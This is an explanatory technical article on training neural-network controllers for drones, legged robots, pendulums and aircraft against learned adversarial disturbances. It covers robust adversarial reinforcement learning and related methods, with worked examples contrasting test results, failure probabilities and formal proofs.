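# Training neural controllers to withstand disturbances, and whether the training yields verifiable reliability

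## What a neural controller must withstand, and three kinds of claim about it

A neural controller is a neural network that reads measurements from a physical system, such as a drone, a legged robot or a car, and computes the commands for its motors or other actuators. Control engineers call the physical system, or a simulation of it, the plant. The network can be small. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) used networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. The network for its simulated two-legged walker, which has 17 state variables and six motorised joints, has roughly 5,700 adjustable numbers.

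Outside the laboratory, a plant (the system being controlled) rarely behaves exactly as its model does. Wind pushes a drone, a payload changes its mass, or a sensor drifts. A disturbance is anything outside the controller's command that changes the outcome. Engineers can prepare a controller by training it on disturbances that a generative model produces, or on ones that a second learned policy, the adversary, picks to make it fail. Controllers trained this way usually tolerate more disturbance than controllers that aren't. Whether they are also reliable, and whether anyone can verify that, depends on whether one claims good performance in tests, a bounded probability of failure, or a mathematical proof.

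### The closed loop and where disturbances enter

At each time step the controller receives a measurement and computes a command. The plant responds by moving to a new state, the sensors measure that state, and the cycle starts again. Because each one's output feeds the other, engineers call the pair a closed loop. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of learning-based control, write the plant as

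x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

where x is the state (positions, angles, speeds), u the command, w the disturbance and k the number of the time step. Errors circulate in such a loop. A wrong measurement leads to a wrong command, the command displaces the plant, and the next measurement starts from the displaced state. For this reason the accuracy of the network on single inputs does not settle how the loop behaves.

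Disturbances can enter at four places, and the survey *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sorts the training methods of the field by them.

| Entry point | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| External forces | The plant receives a push that the controller did not command | Gusts, collisions, a person shoving the robot |
| Plant parameters | The plant responds differently to the same command | Payload mass, friction, leg length |
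| Sensors | The measurement differs from the true state | Noise, time delay, a failed sensor |
| Actuators | The plant receives a different command from the one the controller computed | A worn motor, imprecise execution |

Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, point out that a false measurement does not change the physical state, so it affects the trajectory only if it changes the controller's decision. A change in the plant's dynamics alters the next state directly and so affects the rest of the trajectory.

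The timing of a disturbance also matters. A gust lasts a second or two, while a wrongly estimated mass stays wrong for the whole flight. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks in which disturbances can act at every step, once per episode or at other intervals, and can be random or chosen by an adversary. They found that both standard and robust training algorithms often fell short on the harder tasks, even when disturbances entered at only one point. They attribute this partly to the habit of designing a controller against a single type of disturbance. A controller that does well against pushes may never have been tested against sensor delay.

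A disturbance set or a disturbance distribution can describe what a controller must withstand. The set specifies which disturbances may occur, usually by limiting their size, for example to pushes of up to 5 newtons in any direction and any order. The distribution also specifies how often each disturbance occurs in operation. The set is easier to write down because the distribution requires data from the real environment or, failing that, expert judgement.

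### What the training optimises

Most of these controllers are trained with reinforcement learning, where the controller is called a policy. Training consists of episodes, each a run of the closed loop from a starting state until a time limit or a failure. At every step, a reward function assigns a number to what happened, for instance more for forward speed and less for wasted energy. The total over an episode is called the return. Many algorithms discount it by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The algorithm runs many episodes, mostly in simulation, and adjusts the network's weights to raise the average return.

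Average return is a poor guide to rare failures. Suppose a policy collects 1,000 points in an ordinary episode and none in an episode where the robot falls immediately. If the robot falls in one episode out of a thousand, the average drops from 1,000 to 999, which nobody would notice on a training curve.

The objective can take disturbances into account in several ways, which *Robust Reinforcement Learning* borrows from the theory of optimisation. Write θ for the weights of the network and J(θ, w) for the cost that the loop incurs under disturbance w:

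- Stochastic optimisation minimises the expected value of J(θ, w), with w drawn from a known distribution.
- Robust optimisation minimises the largest value of J(θ, w) over all w in a disturbance set.
- Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the largest expected value over a set of candidate distributions, for cases where the distribution itself is uncertain.

The worst-case version ignores how likely each disturbance is, and the survey notes that its solutions tend to be too conservative for this reason. Writing "the largest value over the set" into a training objective also states an aim without guaranteeing that the network meets it. The algorithm tries a finite number of disturbances and adjusts the weights by trial and error, so the finished network may still fail under a disturbance in the set that was never tried in training.

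### Three kinds of claim

Empirical robustness is measured performance under the disturbances that somebody tried. Such a claim has to specify the disturbances, where they enter the system, the number of episodes, and the measure of success. The result holds for those runs. A tester can also search deliberately for failures. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) calls this falsification: the search for a sequence of disturbances under which the system violates its specification. Finding such a sequence is conclusive, at least for the simulated plant, because anyone can replay it and watch the failure. An unsuccessful search does not prove that there are no failures. The survey describes a convention by which testers deem a system safe when they have found no failure "after adequate exploration", but it also observes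 that proving the absence of failures in a black box (a system whose internals the tester does not use) may take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples.

Reliability is the probability of operating without failure under a stated disturbance distribution. A reliability claim must also define failure precisely, and an estimate from samples needs a confidence level. Corso and colleagues give an aircraft example in which failure means that two planes are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. The failure probability is then the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 when a run contains a failure and 0 when it does not. The claim must also state its time unit, since probabilities per step, per hour and per mission are very different.

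A certificate is a checked mathematical proof that a property holds for every state and every disturbance in a stated set. The proof requires a model of the plant. Brunke and colleagues stress that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem, so a certificate is only as reliable as its plant model. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends strict guarantees where a single violation would be catastrophic, as in a car crash, but notes that they require accurate models and a tolerance for conservative behaviour. Network size is a further obstacle. Corso and colleagues judged in 2021 that one could verify small networks by analysing their weights, but that networks with millions of weights were generally too large. The controllers of Pinto and colleagues have only a few thousand weights, but a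 proof about a closed loop has to cover the plant as well as the network.

Brunke and colleagues define three levels of safety: the system satisfies its constraints for certain, satisfies them with probability p, or is encouraged to satisfy them, typically through a penalty during training. The first level corresponds to a certificate and the second to reliability. The third describes how the controller was trained rather than how it performed in tests, where a controller trained with penalties can do well or badly. They also remark that the probabilistic constraint becomes the certain one when p equals 1, which makes the levels look like degrees of a single kind of claim. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, separates falsification and failure probability estimation from formal methods. This separation is useful because the claims start from different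 specifications and can give very different results for the same controller, as a small example shows.

### One controller, four results

Take a plant with a single state variable, say the distance in metres of a cart from the middle of a track:

x(next) = x + u + w

The controller is u = −0.5x, which can be treated as a neural network with one weight. With this controller, x(next) = 0.5x + w, so each step halves the deviation and adds the disturbance. The controller fails if |x| exceeds 1, where the track ends.

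**Proof.** Suppose that |w| is at most 0.5 and that x starts within 1. Then |x(next)| is at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1. The same argument applies at the next step and every later one, so the cart stays on the track forever. This covers every sequence of disturbances within the bound, including one that an enemy designs with full knowledge of the controller. The bound cannot be any looser. A constant push b drives the cart towards 2b, and starting from the middle, six pushes of 0.51 in a row are enough to take it past the end. (For real networks and plants the one-line calculation gives way to heavier tools such as Lyapunov functions.)

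The proof also depends on the plant model, and disturbances at the other entry points reduce the size of the pushes it covers. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.2, the controller adds an error of up to 0.1 to each step, and the proof covers pushes only up to 0.4. If a worn motor delivers 60% of each command, the loop becomes x(next) = 0.7x + w, and the proof covers pushes only up to 0.3.

**Reliability.** Now let w be Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2, drawn independently at each step. In the long run the variance v of the state satisfies v = 0.25v + 0.04, so v = 0.0533 and the standard deviation is 0.231. Each end of the track is therefore 4.33 standard deviations from the middle, and the state is outside the track at a given step with probability of about 1.5 in 100,000. This calculation assumes the state can pass the limit and return. At 50 steps per second, an hour has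 180,000 steps, of which between two and three fail on average.

The failure rate is also very sensitive to the engineer's assumptions about the wind and the motor. If the standard deviation of w is 0.25 instead of 0.2, the chance of failure rises to about 5.3 in 10,000, some 36 times as high. The worn motor, with the original disturbance, multiplies the original chance by about 24. This plant is simple enough to have a formula for the rate, but for a real plant somebody has to estimate the rate from samples and put a confidence bound on it.

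A **test** runs the loop for 1,000 random steps. The expected number of failed steps is about 0.015, and the chance of a clean record is at least 98.5%. But the same plant in the stronger wind, with 36 times the failure rate, would also produce a clean record in roughly six tests out of ten. The test can show that failures are not common, but it cannot distinguish a controller that fails a few times an hour from one that fails every minute.

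**Adversary.** Starting from x = 0, an adversary that pushes with 0.6 three times moves the state to 0.6, then to 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, then to 0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05, which puts the cart off the track. The chance that three Gaussian draws are all at least 0.6 is about 2.5 in a billion.

The last figure is the probability of one particular route to failure, not the overall failure rate, and other routes are far more likely. A single draw above 1 also throws the cart off the track from the middle, with a probability of about 3 in 10 million, more than a hundred times as high. Corso and colleagues treat the search for the most likely failure as a separate task. In this example, the most likely three-step route from the middle to the end of the track has growing pushes of about 0.19, 0.38 and 0.76, and its probability density is about fifty times that of the adversary's three equal pushes. The rate of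 1.5 in 100,000 includes all routes of every length. Training an adversary only to cause failure does not favour the likely routes, because the adversary may choose any disturbance it can produce, however improbable.

All four results hold for the same controller, and none can replace another. The Gaussian disturbance exceeds the proof's bound of 0.5 in about 1.2% of steps. The proof does not cover those steps, so it gives no failure rate by itself. Combined with the disturbance's distribution, it does give an upper bound. A cart on the track can leave it only in a step where |w| exceeds 0.5, so the chance of leaving in any one step is at most about 1.2%, which is correct but more than 800 times too high.

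The low failure rate does not yield a proof either. A Gaussian has no largest value, so no bound on the disturbance holds with certainty. The rate also depends on the draws being independent, and a steady wind of 0.51 would push the cart off the track within seconds. The adversary's success proves that no certificate can exist for pushes up to 0.6, but it does not determine the failure rate.

### The disturbance as an opponent

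The idea of treating the disturbance as a player with its own aims is older than deep learning. It comes from robust control, the branch of control theory that designs one fixed controller for a range of conditions. *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs* (Başar and Bernhard, 2008) describes the underlying problem as finding controllers that perform acceptably for a family of plants under various disturbances, rather than for a single plant with known inputs.

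H-infinity control, which emerged in the 1980s, made this precise. Let z be the error that the engineer wants to keep small, and let the size of a signal be the square root of the sum of its squared values over time. The H-infinity norm of a linear closed loop is the largest possible ratio of the size of z to the size of w, and the designer looks for a controller that makes this ratio small. For the cart, with z = x, the norm is 2, so if the cart starts in the middle, no disturbance sequence can produce deviations of more than twice its size. Because the norm is 2, the small-gain theorem also guarantees that the loop stays stable if the modelling error, treated as a feedback from z to w, has a gain below 1/2. The worn motor amounts to an error of 0.2, so the cart would still settle in the middle if nothing pushed it, although it can now withstand only smaller pushes.

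Requiring the ratio to stay below some number γ is the same as requiring that the total of z² − γ²w² never be positive, whatever the disturbance. The controller is chosen to make this total small and the disturbance to make it large, so the problem is a zero-sum game. De Souza, Shaked and Fu (1995) described the controller as playing against nature, which can pick the worst possible disturbance. According to *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems Optimal Solutions and Nonlinear Control*, engineers first posed the problem in terms of frequencies, but it was hard to solve in that form, which led Glover and Doyle to solutions in the time domain. Başar then connected these solutions with earlier work on dynamic games.

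Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (a conference paper of 2000, with a journal version in 2005), brought the game into reinforcement learning. They were worried about controllers trained on an imperfect model. They argued that a modelling error acts on the loop like a disturbance that can be strongly correlated over time, so the usual assumption of Gaussian noise may not hold. They therefore trained two policies together: an actor that issues the commands and a "disturber" that looks for the worst push. The objective is the ordinary reward plus γ²w², where w is the size of the push. The actor tries to raise the objective and the disturber tries to lower it, so the added term penalizes the disturber for large pushes. A smaller γ weakens this penalty and makes the disturber stronger, and if γ is too small the game has no solution.

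Morimoto and Doya tested the method on a simulated pendulum. Near the upright position, where the equations are almost linear, the learned controller converged to the one that H-infinity theory gives analytically. The harder task was to swing the pendulum up from below. Both the robust controller and a standard one learned this with a weight of 1 kilogram and a friction coefficient of 0.01. When they raised the weight to 3 kilograms and the friction coefficient to 0.3, only the robust controller could still swing the pendulum up. On the original pendulum, however, the standard controller needed fewer swings than the robust one.

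The two halves of this experiment support different claims. The linear case has an exact solution for comparison, and the theory's guarantees apply to it. The swing-up was tested in simulation with one altered pendulum, which shows empirical robustness on a very small test set. Later work has mostly followed the second half. Pinto and colleagues cite H-infinity control as their inspiration for training deep networks against an adversary, and *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025), a method for quadrotors, still poses H-infinity control as a game between a user and an adversary. The linear theory gives the worst disturbance exactly through an equation, but these methods rely on a second network to learn it, and that network may learn a milder disturbance.

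## Training against a learned adversary

The second network learns in the same way as the first, with the sign of the reward reversed. At each time step both policies observe the state. The controller μ issues a command, the adversary ν issues a disturbance, and the simulator computes the next state and a reward r. The controller receives r and the adversary receives −r. If R(μ, ν) is the expected return when the two play against each other, the designer looks for the controller that achieves

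max over μ of [ min over ν of R(μ, ν) ]

The inner minimum is the controller's return against the most harmful adversary, and the outer maximum selects the controller with the highest such return. The game is zero-sum because one side's gain is the other's loss. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither side can improve its return by changing only its own policy.

### What the designer can optimise

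Worst-case return is one possible objective, and the choice of objective affects which controller ranks best. Suppose an engineer tests three controllers on the same 100 simulated plants, which differ in mass and friction.

| Controller | Returns | Mean | Mean of the worst ten | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 on 95 plants, 0 on 5 | 950 | 500 | 0 |
| B | 950 on 99 plants, 300 on 1 | 943.5 | 885 | 300 |
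| C | 900 on 95 plants, 600 on 5 | 885 | 750 | 600 |

A ranks first by the mean, though it fails completely on five plants. C ranks first by the worst case, and B by conditional value at risk, the mean of the worst fraction of outcomes (here a tenth). Like the mean, conditional value at risk requires a distribution of plants.

Pinto and colleagues aim to optimize conditional value at risk, E[ρ | ρ ≤ Q_α(ρ)], where ρ is the return on a randomly drawn plant and Q_α(ρ) is the return that a fraction α of plants fall below. An earlier method, EPOpt, computes this tail directly by drawing many masses and frictions and training on the worst results. Pinto and colleagues instead use an adversary and replace α with a limit on its force. A limit of zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning, and a higher limit moves the training towards worse outcomes. The substitution is loose because they give no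 formula for converting a force into a percentile, and the adversary's pushes are not drawn from a distribution of plants.

A fourth objective, modelled on H-infinity control, divides the total cost by the total squared disturbance. For the cart from the previous section, with x(next) = 0.5x + w and a cost of x² per step, a constant push w holds the cart at x = 2w. Each step there costs 4w², so the ratio is 4 whether the push is 0.1 or 0.4. An adversary that maximises the cost will always push as hard as it can, but one that maximises the ratio gains from a harder push only if the cost grows faster than the square of the push, as it would if leaving the track carried a large penalty.

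The limit on the adversary can also apply to the total disturbance instead of to each step. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) caps the total squared disturbance over T steps at Tε, so the squared disturbance averages at most ε per step. The paper studies control under both random noise and an adversary, which combines the ordinary problem with only noise and the H-infinity problem with only an adversary. A cap on the total permits disturbances that a cap on each step rules out. For example, pushes of 0.2 at every step hold the cart at 0.4, well inside the track. Over 100 steps, their squares add up to 100 × 0.04 = 4. Under the same cap, an adversary could instead make a single push of 2, which is enough to throw the cart off the track at once.

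Average-case and adversarial objectives sometimes coincide. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* uses the equivalence between a game against a hypothetical adversary and a risk-sensitive objective with exponential utility, which weights bad outcomes exponentially more than good ones. The game's equilibrium gives the optimal risk-sensitive policy, so a designer can find the same controller by solving either problem.

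### How RARL trains the two policies

Pinto and colleagues called their method Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, or RARL. It starts from random weights for both networks and then alternates:

1. Hold the adversary fixed, run a batch of episodes, and update the controller to raise its return. Repeat this for a set number of updates.
2. Hold the controller fixed, run new episodes, and update the adversary to lower the controller's return. Repeat this too for a set number of updates.
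3. Go back to the first step.

The adversary has to keep learning because the controller could otherwise adapt to one fixed pattern of pushes. Both networks are trained with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change a policy. The baseline in the experiments is TRPO without an adversary.

The five tasks run in the physics simulator MuJoCo. For each one, the designers chose by hand where the adversary may push.

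| Task | Plant | Where the adversary pushes |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | A pole balanced on a cart | Centre of the pole |
| HalfCheetah | A flat two-legged runner | Torso and both feet |
| Swimmer | Three links in a viscous fluid | Centre of the body |
| Hopper | A one-legged jumper | Foot |
| Walker2d | A flat two-legged walker | Both feet |

The adversary applies forces at selected points so that it can target known weak spots. Pinto and colleagues compare an adversary that shares the controller's motors to a driving instructor fighting a student for the wheel. In a simulator, the adversary can also do things the controller can't, such as change the friction mid-step. Setting the force limit requires a compromise. With an unreasonably high limit, the adversary can always prevent the controller from completing the task. Training becomes unstable well before that point because almost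 all the sampled attempts end in failure.

The learned pushes on the pendulum are easy to interpret. If the cart is standing still and the pole leans, the adversary pushes the pole further over. If the cart is moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushes the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart has to speed up to stay beneath it and may run out of track. A push the other way would do less harm, since the controller could slow the cart down.

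### What the RARL experiments found

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with each method, using different random seeds (starting values for the random numbers in training). They ran 100 training iterations on the pendulum and 500 on the other tasks. The best policy of each method scored as follows in the unmodified simulator, with no adversary present:

| Task | Baseline | RARL |
|---|---|---|
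| InvertedPendulum | 1000 ± 0.0 | 1000 ± 0.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | 3614 ± 2.16 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

RARL leads by about 7% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Walker2d and trails by about 1% on Swimmer and Hopper. These figures come from the best of 50 runs, so they are a poor guide to what a single run would produce. Averaged over all 50 policies, RARL scored higher on all four harder tasks, and its runs on Hopper also varied much less. This is useful in practice because only a small fraction of ordinary training runs produce a stable gait on tasks such as Walker2d. However, RARL uses more simulation per iteration because the adversary's updates need their own episodes.

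In their first test of robustness, Pinto and colleagues froze each finished controller and trained a new adversary against it. RARL's controllers held up better, which the researchers attribute to training against similar adversaries.

The tests with altered plants depart further from the training conditions. Both methods trained with the simulator's standard mass and friction, and were then tested with a different torso (or pendulum) mass, different friction, or both. The tests omitted Swimmer, which these changes hardly affect. The baseline's return fell sharply when the friction differed from its training value, and RARL's fell less. When mass and friction both changed on Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL scored significantly higher than the baseline for most combinations. RARL's adversary had only applied forces, so some of the robustness carried over to a different kind of change. The results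 are average returns over a grid of values in simulation, and the paper does not report how often the robots fell.

### Overfitting to one adversary

A controller can learn to counter only the adversary it trains against. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot that walks east in a wind from the north or the south. If the adversary always sends wind from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it keeps leaning when the wind stops.

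The same effect can occur with the cart. Suppose the adversary pushes with a constant +0.3 and the controller learns to add a fixed −0.3 to its usual command. The two cancel, so the cart stays in the middle. When the push stops, the correction alone moves the cart to −0.6. If the push reverses to −0.3, the cart goes to −0.6, −0.9 and −1.05 in three steps and leaves the track. With the original controller, a steady push of the same size in either direction would never move the cart more than 0.6 from the middle. So a controller that scores perfectly against its own adversary can be less robust than it was before training.

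The minimax problem may have no equilibrium in which each side plays a single fixed policy. An equilibrium may require a random mixture of policies, such as an adversary that randomly chooses to push north or south before each episode and keeps that direction throughout. The usual adversary network cannot represent this because it outputs either one push per state or a push with independent random noise at every step. Such noise averages out over time, unlike a steady wind.

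Vinitsky and colleagues tested whether this happens by swapping opponents. They trained several controller-adversary pairs from different seeds, then tested each controller against the adversaries from the other runs. Controllers trained against a single adversary scored well against their own and very badly against any other. Each adversary could add up to a quarter of the controller's range to its commands, so all the adversaries drew on the same permitted disturbances. Training had therefore not exposed these controllers to the worst case even among the disturbances it permitted.

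The proposed remedy is a population. The algorithm starts several adversaries from different random weights, draws one at random for each episode, and updates only the ones that played. If the controller over-adapts to one adversary, another can profit by pushing the other way. Controllers trained with three adversaries held up when the testers swapped in the adversaries from other seeds. Since this could also mean that the adversaries were weaker, the authors rely on a second test with eight changed friction patterns that no controller had met in training. The average returns over ten seeds were:

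| Task | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random mass and friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant (four-legged) | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

The last column is domain randomisation, which draws the plant's parameters at random during training. The population of adversaries helps a great deal on Hopper and moderately on HalfCheetah, but on Ant, five adversaries do no better than one. Training against a single adversary helps only some of the time. It nearly doubled the return on these Hopper tests, but on a separate grid of masses and frictions it scored 1094, below the 1182 of ordinary training.

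This disagrees with Pinto and colleagues, who found a consistent benefit from one adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the hand-picked points of attack in RARL explain the difference. If they are right, part of RARL's robustness came from the designers' knowledge of the robots, and a user would need similar knowledge of any new plant. Adding more adversaries does not always help. The total amount of simulation was fixed, so each adversary got less training as more were added, and on Hopper the test return peaked at three adversaries.

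### Instability of the alternating updates

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied the alternating scheme on the simplest plants for which the theory has an exact answer. In a linear-quadratic problem the plant is linear and the cost is a sum of squares. One of their examples has a single state:

x(next) = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w

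The controller is u = −Kx and the adversary is w = −Lx, so each has one adjustable number. The closed loop multiplies the state x by 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L at every step, and it is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1. The cost per step is x² + u² − 2.0736w², where the last term penalises the adversary for large disturbances. At the equilibrium, K is about −5.50, L is about 0.88, and the factor is 0.36.

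Suppose training starts from K = −4.6 with no disturbance. The factor is 0.63, so the loop is stable. If K stays fixed while the adversary improves, the total cost from a starting state of 1 rises from 37 at L = 0 to 103 at L = 2 and 513 at L = 2.4. The cost grows without bound as L approaches 2.47, where the factor reaches 1, so the adversary's problem has no solution and its updates drive the loop into instability.

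Training also fails from a more cautious start. With K = −6.6, the adversary has a best response, L = −2.56, and the loop remains stable. The next phase holds this L fixed and improves the controller. But the objective credits the controller with the square of the disturbance, and this adversary's disturbance is proportional to the state, so the controller can lower its cost by letting the state grow. At K = −3 the factor is 0.97 and the total cost is −54, and the cost falls without limit as K approaches −2.92, where the loop becomes unstable. Both failures occur with exact gradients, so sampling noise does not cause them.

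Zhang and colleagues replaced the alternation with two nested loops. The inner loop trains the adversary to its best answer against the current controller, and the outer loop then changes the controller by one small step. The first controller must be robustly stabilising, which means roughly that the adversary's best answer exists and leaves the loop stable. One can check this for a given controller by solving a matrix inequality numerically. They proved that, if the steps are small enough, every later controller is also robustly stabilising and the sequence converges to the equilibrium.

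This result covers linear plants with quadratic costs. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* also studies convergence only in that setting, for an algorithm that trains a policy together with a network that predicts the policy's future cost. Neither result extends to a deep network that controls a robot whose feet strike the ground. The negative examples don't transfer directly to RARL either, because Pinto and colleagues cap the adversary's force, whereas these examples only penalize it. They do show that alternating updates can diverge even on a plant with one state and two adjustable parameters, so convergence on a walking robot can't be assumed.

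### An adversary too strong to learn from

When a plant is hard to stabilise, learning to topple it is easier than learning to control it. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, warn that an adversary that becomes too strong for the controller can destabilise the plant, bias the sampled data and even make the final controller less robust. For example, a walker that falls within half a second in every episode produces no data about walking. Zhai, Luo and colleagues therefore add a stability constraint to the training, but according to Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, such constraints need extra tuning and computation.

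Lee and Lee change the adversary's objective instead. Their method, cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training (CoDRA), uses the logarithm of the ratio of accumulated cost J₁ to accumulated squared disturbance J₂, which equals ln J₁ − ln J₂. The adversary then gains from a larger disturbance only if it raises J₁ by a larger percentage than J₂. The controller's updates change in size but keep the direction they would have without J₂, so the method affects the controller indirectly, through the disturbances it meets.

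The ratio has a weakness when disturbances are very small. A pendulum that starts slightly off balance incurs some cost even when nobody pushes it, so the ratio becomes arbitrarily large as the disturbance shrinks to zero. Lee and Lee's implementation adds 1 to the size estimates it divides by, which greatly weakens the adversary's incentive to stop pushing altogether.

They compared CoDRA with several alternatives on a single and a double inverted pendulum, with twenty seeds per method. All the methods build on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm that trains a policy with the help of a critic, a second network that predicts the future cost of an action. RARL appears in a DDPG version with the same force channel and limit as CoDRA. For the tests, Lee and Lee removed the adversary and applied a constant sideways force to the upper link. The average costs on the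 double pendulum, where a fall ends the episode with a penalty, were:

| Force | CoDRA | Best alternative | CoDRA episodes that ended in a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random force) | 0% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random force) | 0% |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) | 8% |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) | 78% |

During training, the adversary could push with a force of up to 5. At a force of 4, the five main alternatives fell in 54 to 100% of episodes, so CoDRA's advantage inside the training range is large. The advantage nearly disappears at a force of 6, just outside that range, where CoDRA fell in 78% of episodes and its lead over RARL is only marginally significant.

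"Random force" in the table is plain DDPG with a random push at every step instead of a learned adversary. Among the alternatives to CoDRA, it performed best when the test force was absent or weak, which shows that part of the benefit of adversarial training comes merely from disturbing the plant. It did not match CoDRA at any force level.

CoDRA transferred unevenly to changed masses. Lee and Lee tested nine combinations of link masses on the double pendulum, with no disturbing force applied. CoDRA had the lowest cost in eight of them. In the ninth, with a light lower link and a heavy upper one, its cost was 6.17, against 1.65 for the best method, which trains with disturbed commands. Averaged over all nine, CoDRA's lead over training with a random force was too small to distinguish from chance.

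On the single pendulum, CoDRA had no advantage. Its cost without any force was 1.91, against 0.59 for RARL and 0.61 for plain DDPG. At a force of 6, its cost was 34.1, against 28.5 for RARL. The twenty CoDRA runs varied so much that none of these differences is significant. Lee and Lee suggest that restraining the adversary helps where an unrestrained one would cause falls that the controller cannot recover from, and this plant recovers easily by itself. They also state that the method offers no formal H-infinity guarantee, because CoDRA computes the ratio only for the adversary it trained, not for the worst possible disturbance.

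### Adversaries that alter the commands

Some adversaries act on the controller's commands rather than on the robot's body. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, proposed two versions. In the probabilistic version, the adversary's command replaces the controller's with probability α at each step, which resembles occasional gross faults. In the noisy version, the motors receive the blend (1 − α)a + αw, where a is the controller's command and w is the adversary's. This resembles motors that are never quite accurate. Because the adversary acts only through the motors, the designer does not have to choose where it attacks, and the disturbance can never exceed what the motors can do. However, the adversary also cannot imitate a push on a part that no motor moves.

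Nobody has to train a second policy to find the worst alteration of a command. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, build the adversary into the critic. Their critic Q predicts the return of action a in state s on the assumption that every later action suffers the worst possible change δ of size up to ε:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ min over |δ| ≤ ε of Q(s′, a′ + δ) ]

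Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the controller's next command. Nie and colleagues proved that repeatedly applying this formula converges to the controller's true value against its best adversary, that each improvement step leaves the controller at least as good as before, and that the whole procedure converges to the optimal controller. The proofs assume the algorithm computes the minimum exactly, but in the program the critic is a neural network and a gradient search finds an approximate δ. The program also blends the worst-case critic with an ordinary one to preserve performance without disturbances.

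They compared the method with TD3 (a successor to DDPG) and with the better of Tessler and colleagues' two versions. The table shows the return without disturbance, followed after the slash by the return under the strongest attack they tried.

| Task | TD3 | Tessler and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5548 / 719 | 705 / 56 | 6228 / 2853 |
| Walker2d | 3953 / 740 | 2616 / 1070 | 4725 / 1172 |
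| Hopper | 3155 / 621 | 2865 / 806 | 3618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9745 / 2941 | 1461 / 676 | 12088 / 3228 |

The returns without disturbance are high, so robustness did not reduce performance here. Under the strongest attack, the new method clearly beats the next best only on Ant. On the other three tasks, its lead is smaller than one standard error. The robust controllers also lose 54% to 75% of their return under this attack, so they are robust only compared with the others.

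Tessler and colleagues' methods do badly without disturbances in this comparison, especially on Ant and HalfCheetah. Lee and Lee found the same on the single pendulum, where the probabilistic version had a cost of 4.24 and the noisy version 8.17, against 0.61 for DDPG. In both cases, the developers of a competing method ran the comparison and may have tuned the older method less carefully. But the probabilistic version did best in Lee and Lee's mass tests where the tip was heaviest, so training with disturbed commands seems to protect against some changes to the plant that training against a force adversary does not.

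### A fixed-wing aircraft

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2025) applies RARL to the most realistic plant among these studies, a simulated uncrewed aeroplane with a mass of 4.9 kilograms and a wingspan of 2.1 metres. The simulation includes sensor noise, command delay, steady wind of 3 to 7 metres per second and gusts. The controller has to follow figure-of-eight paths.

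The adversary changes the six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and moments. Limits based on flight data restrict how large these changes can be and how fast they can grow from one step to the next, so the changes represent plausible errors in the aerodynamic model. A comparison group received random changes within the same limits during training.

For each method and training length, Marquis and colleagues trained four policies and flew each one 1,000 times. The test disturbances came from an adversary trained against a separate, conventionally designed controller, to avoid favouring either group.

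| Training | Iterations | Mean path error (m) | Largest path error (m, average over flights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 4.76 | 8.50 |
| Random | 500 | 4.94 | 8.81 |
| Adversarial | 100 | 5.83 | 10.85 |
| Adversarial | 500 | 4.21 | 6.46 |

The adversarial policies performed worst after 100 iterations but best after 500, so stopping early would have suggested that the adversary does harm. Their advantage after 500 iterations is clearer in the large errors than in the average ones. The best randomly trained policy had a smaller mean error than the worst adversarial one (4.37 against 4.45 metres), but all four adversarial policies had a smaller largest error than any of the eight randomly trained ones. The adversarial policies rarely strayed more than 15 metres from the path, while the other groups occasionally strayed up to 25. However, four policies per group is a small sample, and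 flying each policy 1,000 times does not make up for it, because the training itself is random.

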